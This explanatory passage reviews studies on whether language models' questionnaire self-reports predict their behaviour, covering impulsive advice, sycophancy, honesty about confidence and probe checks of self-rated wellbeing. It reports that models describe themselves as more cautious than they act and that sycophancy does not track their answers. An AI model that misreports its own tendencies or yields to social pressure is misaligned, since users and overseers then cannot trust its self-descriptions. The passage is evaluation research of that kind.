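The researchers ran 25 models 20 times on each scenario. The models wrote free answers, and an LLM judge matched each answer to one of the two actions or marked it "neutral" if the model refused. Because models often hedge, the prompt told them to commit to one action. The results therefore show which action a model favours when a user insists on an answer. A model that would normally tell the user to check their savings first might look more impulsive than it is.

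To compare self-reports with advice, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of annotators agreed. This was sensible because a generally cautious model might still recommend quick action when nearly everyone would. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 for impulsiveness on a scale from 1 to 7, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

That contrast is less decisive than it seems, because a score of 4 out of 7 doesn't mean choosing the impulsive action half the time. A model with only a slight leaning may also choose the same action on nearly every run. Even when people were evenly split on a scenario, repeated answers from one model agreed more than 90% of the time on average. A more serious problem is that models' self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked against one another, and a company choosing between assistants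 needs that ranking to be right.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, offer the best evidence that self-reports can work. They point out that even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with specific behaviours. A person's intention to do a particular thing in a particular situation correlates with doing it at about 0.47. They therefore compared general statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with statements about the task, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

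They tested 11 models on four tasks, giving the questionnaire both earlier in the same conversation and in a separate one. They calculated each correlation below within a single model, across 54 combinations of settings and prompts, and then averaged the results across models.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to social pressure) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
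| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the specific statements had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks. The Big Five statements predicted almost nothing on those tasks, with correlations of no more than 0.07. So the wording of a questionnaire matters, and some of the earlier failures probably came from questions that were too general.

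In the implicit bias task, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this result from research on people and count it as consistent with their theory. A stable negative correlation can predict behaviour, but only if users know in advance that it is negative. Including this task lowers the average correlation from 0.40 to 0.25.

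The separate conversations are closer to what the company would face, because an assistant won't see a questionnaire when it pays an invoice. Most of the correlation for honesty remained, and the negative correlation for implicit bias was at least as strong as before. For sycophancy, the models' answers to the questionnaire were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). One model, Qwen 235B, behaved in almost the opposite way when the questionnaire was absent (−0.96).

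The questionnaire seems to have changed the models' behaviour. It came in opposite versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever approach the questions described. A questionnaire about asking permission could make an assistant ask permission for the rest of that conversation. The assistant's answers would then closely match its actions, but the company would learn nothing about how it would act in the next conversation.

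Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept clear positive correlations between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations (0.65 and 0.66), while the other nine models did not. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it didn't restore the correlation with behaviour in any of the nine. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, by contrast, characters strongly affected both the models' self-reports and the social media posts they wrote. A character may influence how a model writes more easily than what it chooses to do.

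These findings are compatible with those of Contreras because the two studies tested different things. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether one model's answers and behaviour change together when its settings change. Contreras tested whether models that report more of a behaviour than other models also show more of it. An assistant's answers could change along with its behaviour even if it describes itself as more cautious than another assistant that is actually safer.

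If the company tries a questionnaire anyway, it should ask about particular actions, such as what the assistant does when a user hasn't replied to a request for approval. It should run the payment tasks in separate conversations and compare each answer with the log. Answers to specific questions may still be wrong. Song and colleagues asked models about particular habits, and only about half of the answers matched what the models did. But the company would at least learn from each mismatch which claim it shouldn't believe.

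### Ratings of inner states

All the items so far describe behaviour that someone can check. If an assistant agrees that it asks before paying, the payment log can show whether it does. There is no comparable record of whether it feels uneasy about large payments. Researchers don't agree on what would show that a model was uneasy, or even on whether it can be. Contreras avoided the problem by writing "I tend to" in items instead of "I feel".

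Some developers ask models about their inner states. Anthropic, for example, asks models to rate their own sentiment on a numerical scale as part of its welfare assessments. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what such ratings track in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They studied four states they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

They used a probe as the standard of comparison. A probe is a measurement taken from the numbers inside a model while it processes text. To build the wellbeing probe, they had each model answer neutral questions under two prompts, one telling it to be happy and the other telling it to be sad. The difference between the model's average internal activity under the two prompts gave a direction from "sad" to "happy", and the probe measured how far along this direction the model's activity was at any point. Pushing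 the activity towards "happy" also made the model's writing seem happier to an LLM judge, which suggests that the probe measured something relevant.

Each model then held 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After each turn, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9, with an equivalent question for each of the other states. They removed the question and answer before the next turn. They took probe readings from the model's last reply, before the question, and again as it began to answer.

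The models' ratings were only weakly related to the earlier probe reading. Over the ten turns, the probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose. A difference of one standard deviation in the earlier reading went with a difference of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the ratings, depending on the state, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 for the later reading.

Asking the model about its feelings moved the probe reading by a median of about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary next turn. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far, so the effect wasn't specific to questions about feelings. This makes it hard to use a rating as evidence of how the model was "feeling" before anyone asked.

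Some evidence suggests that the ratings draw on information inside the model. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's internal activity along a probe's direction, the matching rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. They also cite work by Lindsey in which models could sometimes detect a concept that researchers had added to the models' internal activity. Both results suggest that a model's answers about itself can depend on more than the words in the conversation, but neither shows that an ordinary self-rating is accurate.

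The ratings were not specific to the state being rated, though. Of the four probes, the one for that state had the strongest link with the rating in only 9 of 32 combinations, and chance would give about 8. The models' ratings of themselves also tracked their ratings of the user almost as closely as they tracked their ratings of "the assistant". So when a model reports being happy, its answer may reflect the general mood of the conversation, including the user's mood.

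Larger models in the study did no better at tracking the earlier reading, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters and none could reason before answering, so today's leading models might give different results. The probes came from text that models wrote under instructions to act happy or sad, so they may detect a cheerful tone rather than a state that exists apart from the text. The later reading also comes from the same computation step as the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Even if ratings and probes matched better, researchers would still have to argue that either one measures wellbeing.
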